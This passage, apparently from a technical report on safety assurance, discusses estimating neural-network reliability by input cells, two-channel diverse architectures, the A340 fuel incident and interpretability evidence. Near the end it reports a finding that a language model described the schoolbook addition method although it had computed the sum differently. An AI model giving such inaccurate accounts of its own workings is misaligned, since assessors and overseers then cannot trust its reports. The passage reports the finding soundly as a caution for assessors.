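One partial remedy is to learn more about a network's behaviour without explaining it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide all possible inputs into small cells and test the network inside each one. If a share Opᵢ of future inputs falls in cell i, and the network misclassifies a proportion λᵢ of the inputs there, the overall probability of misclassification is

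λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

This is the earlier formula for types of demand, with one type for each cell. The method has four steps:

- Choose cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that images of different things usually differ by some minimum distance.
- Estimate how often each cell will occur in use, by smoothing the distribution of the available data.
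- Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. This measures its local robustness, meaning how well its answer survives small changes to the input.
- Multiply each error rate by the cell's share of use and add up the results.

In the simplest example, each input is a point in a square, and the network has to sort the points into two classes. Zhao and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells. They also try simplified versions of the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

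| Data | Error on ordinary test data | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The higher estimates for images probably reflect a real weakness, since small changes to an image can change a network's answer. They also depend on the assumption that all variations within a cell are equally likely. If the harmful variations rarely occur in service, the estimates are too high.

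The low figure for the square is more worrying. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of future use. If so, the ordinary test error estimates the same probability as their method. But their 97.5% upper bound is 0.49%, far below the 1.8% test error. Unless the test set was small or unrepresentative by chance, the method has missed some of the errors.

One possible reason is how it labels cells that contain no data. The network classifies random inputs from the cell, and the majority answer is treated as correct. If a network consistently fails to see people in reflective jackets, and the cells for such images contain no data, those cells will be labeled "no person" and the misses will count as successes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest asking people to label regions where the network might do very badly.

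Images would also need too many cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so dividing the range of each number in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. For CIFAR10, Zhao and colleagues compress each image to 16 numbers and test only the 23,000 most frequent cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, that takes about 43 hours.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the most frequent cells with a random sample and apply the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. They also connect the method to a conventional analysis of how a misclassification could lead to an accident, such as the underwater vehicle coming too close to a pipeline. The analysis shows which misclassifications are dangerous, but not why the network makes them.

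Dong and colleagues' results also show why robustness isn't a substitute for reliability. They trained the ground vehicle's network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. Its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81 for traffic signs. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

### A simple second channel

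Another remedy is to leave the network opaque and add a component that engineers understand well. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex, so engineers expect it to fail sometimes. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever cause it to fail dangerously.

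In the factory, channel A could be the network and channel B a pressure mat around the robot with very simple logic. Let p_A be the probability that the network fails on a given approach, and p_B the probability that the mat's design contains a dangerous fault. The system can fail only if the network fails and the mat is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect channel B, which is that it fails every time channel A does. Then

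P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two software channels is normally a mistake, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Here we can multiply p_A by p_B because p_B is the probability that the mat's design contains a fault, not the probability that the mat fails on a particular input. Whether the design contains a fault doesn't depend on who is approaching. Once we know p_A and p_B, learning that the network has just missed somebody doesn't change the probability that the mat has a fault.

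In practice, an assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B, and doubts about one may affect the other. For example, if both teams misunderstood how close people may safely come, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something defeats both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's average estimates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, works through a case in which P_B is ten times lower, at 10⁻³. The total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C now makes up nearly all of it.

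An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a shared flaw can defeat a backup. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. The factory would make the same mistake if it wired the mat to stop the robot only when the network reported its own fault.

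The result also assumes that the hardware works and that very little equipment connects the channels. It covers only failures to stop the robot, not false alarms, which a second channel can add. For a component that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the main channel behaves unsafely. Something else must then take over.

For the factory, 10⁻⁵ per approach is still too high, because at ten approaches an hour it comes to 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the SIL 1 limit. Testing the network on 30,000 approaches without a miss could support a p_A of 10⁻⁴ and bring the product down to the limit, but a C of 10⁻⁵ per approach would exceed the limit on its own.

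The average also combines two very different situations. There is a 99% chance that the mat's design is perfect, in which case the system never fails through a design fault unless something defeats both channels. In the remaining 1% of cases, the worst outcome is a dangerous failure every 100 hours. If 1,000 factories install the same design, either all of the installations have the fault or none do, so we shouldn't expect ten bad ones.

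The two-channel result supports premise 1 for the network, since an assessor needs to know only the network's failure rate. But the assessor must still understand the mat, because its p_B has to come from a simple design, analysis and perhaps a formal proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admit that nobody has experience of estimating them. The approach is therefore most useful where a simple device can do the safety job, as a mat can by detecting anyone who steps on it. No equally simple device can recognise every pedestrian who is about to cross a road.

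### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara assessed four explanation tools against four software development activities that safety standards call for, such as specifying requirements and checking the internal structure. They rated each tool as partly useful at best, and none helped manage the quality of the training process.

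*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence about internal mechanisms and evidence from operation as separate kinds of support for a safety case. It also states that people can't interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. This is too strong as a general statement, because Lindsey and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced some of the steps inside one of Anthropic's language models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. Replacing that representation with the one for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the step caused the answer.

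Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model's own explanations can be wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method taught in schools, although it had calculated the sum differently. An assessor therefore shouldn't accept a model's explanation of how it works as evidence of its mechanism.

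A similar finding about the emergency stop could show engineers what to test. If they found that the network relies heavily on the shape of a helmet, they could stage approaches by people without helmets, as with the reflective jackets. If the network then missed several people, they would have identified a dangerous weakness without waiting for an accident and would know which other sites to warn.

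Partial understanding is much harder to use for showing that a failure rate is low. Suppose engineers could prove that the network never misses anyone in a quarter of all approaches. Of the 3,000 approaches without a miss, 2,250 would belong to the other three quarters, where the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/2,250. Multiplying by three quarters gives an overall bound of 10⁻³, the same as the factory had without the proof.

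Interpretability could still help by strengthening an assessor's prior confidence. Under conservative Bayesian inference, raising the prior confidence that the miss probability is at most 10⁻⁴ from 50% to 80% nearly halves the number of clean approaches needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³. But the assessor would have to justify that increase, and there is no established way to derive it from a partial account of how a network works.
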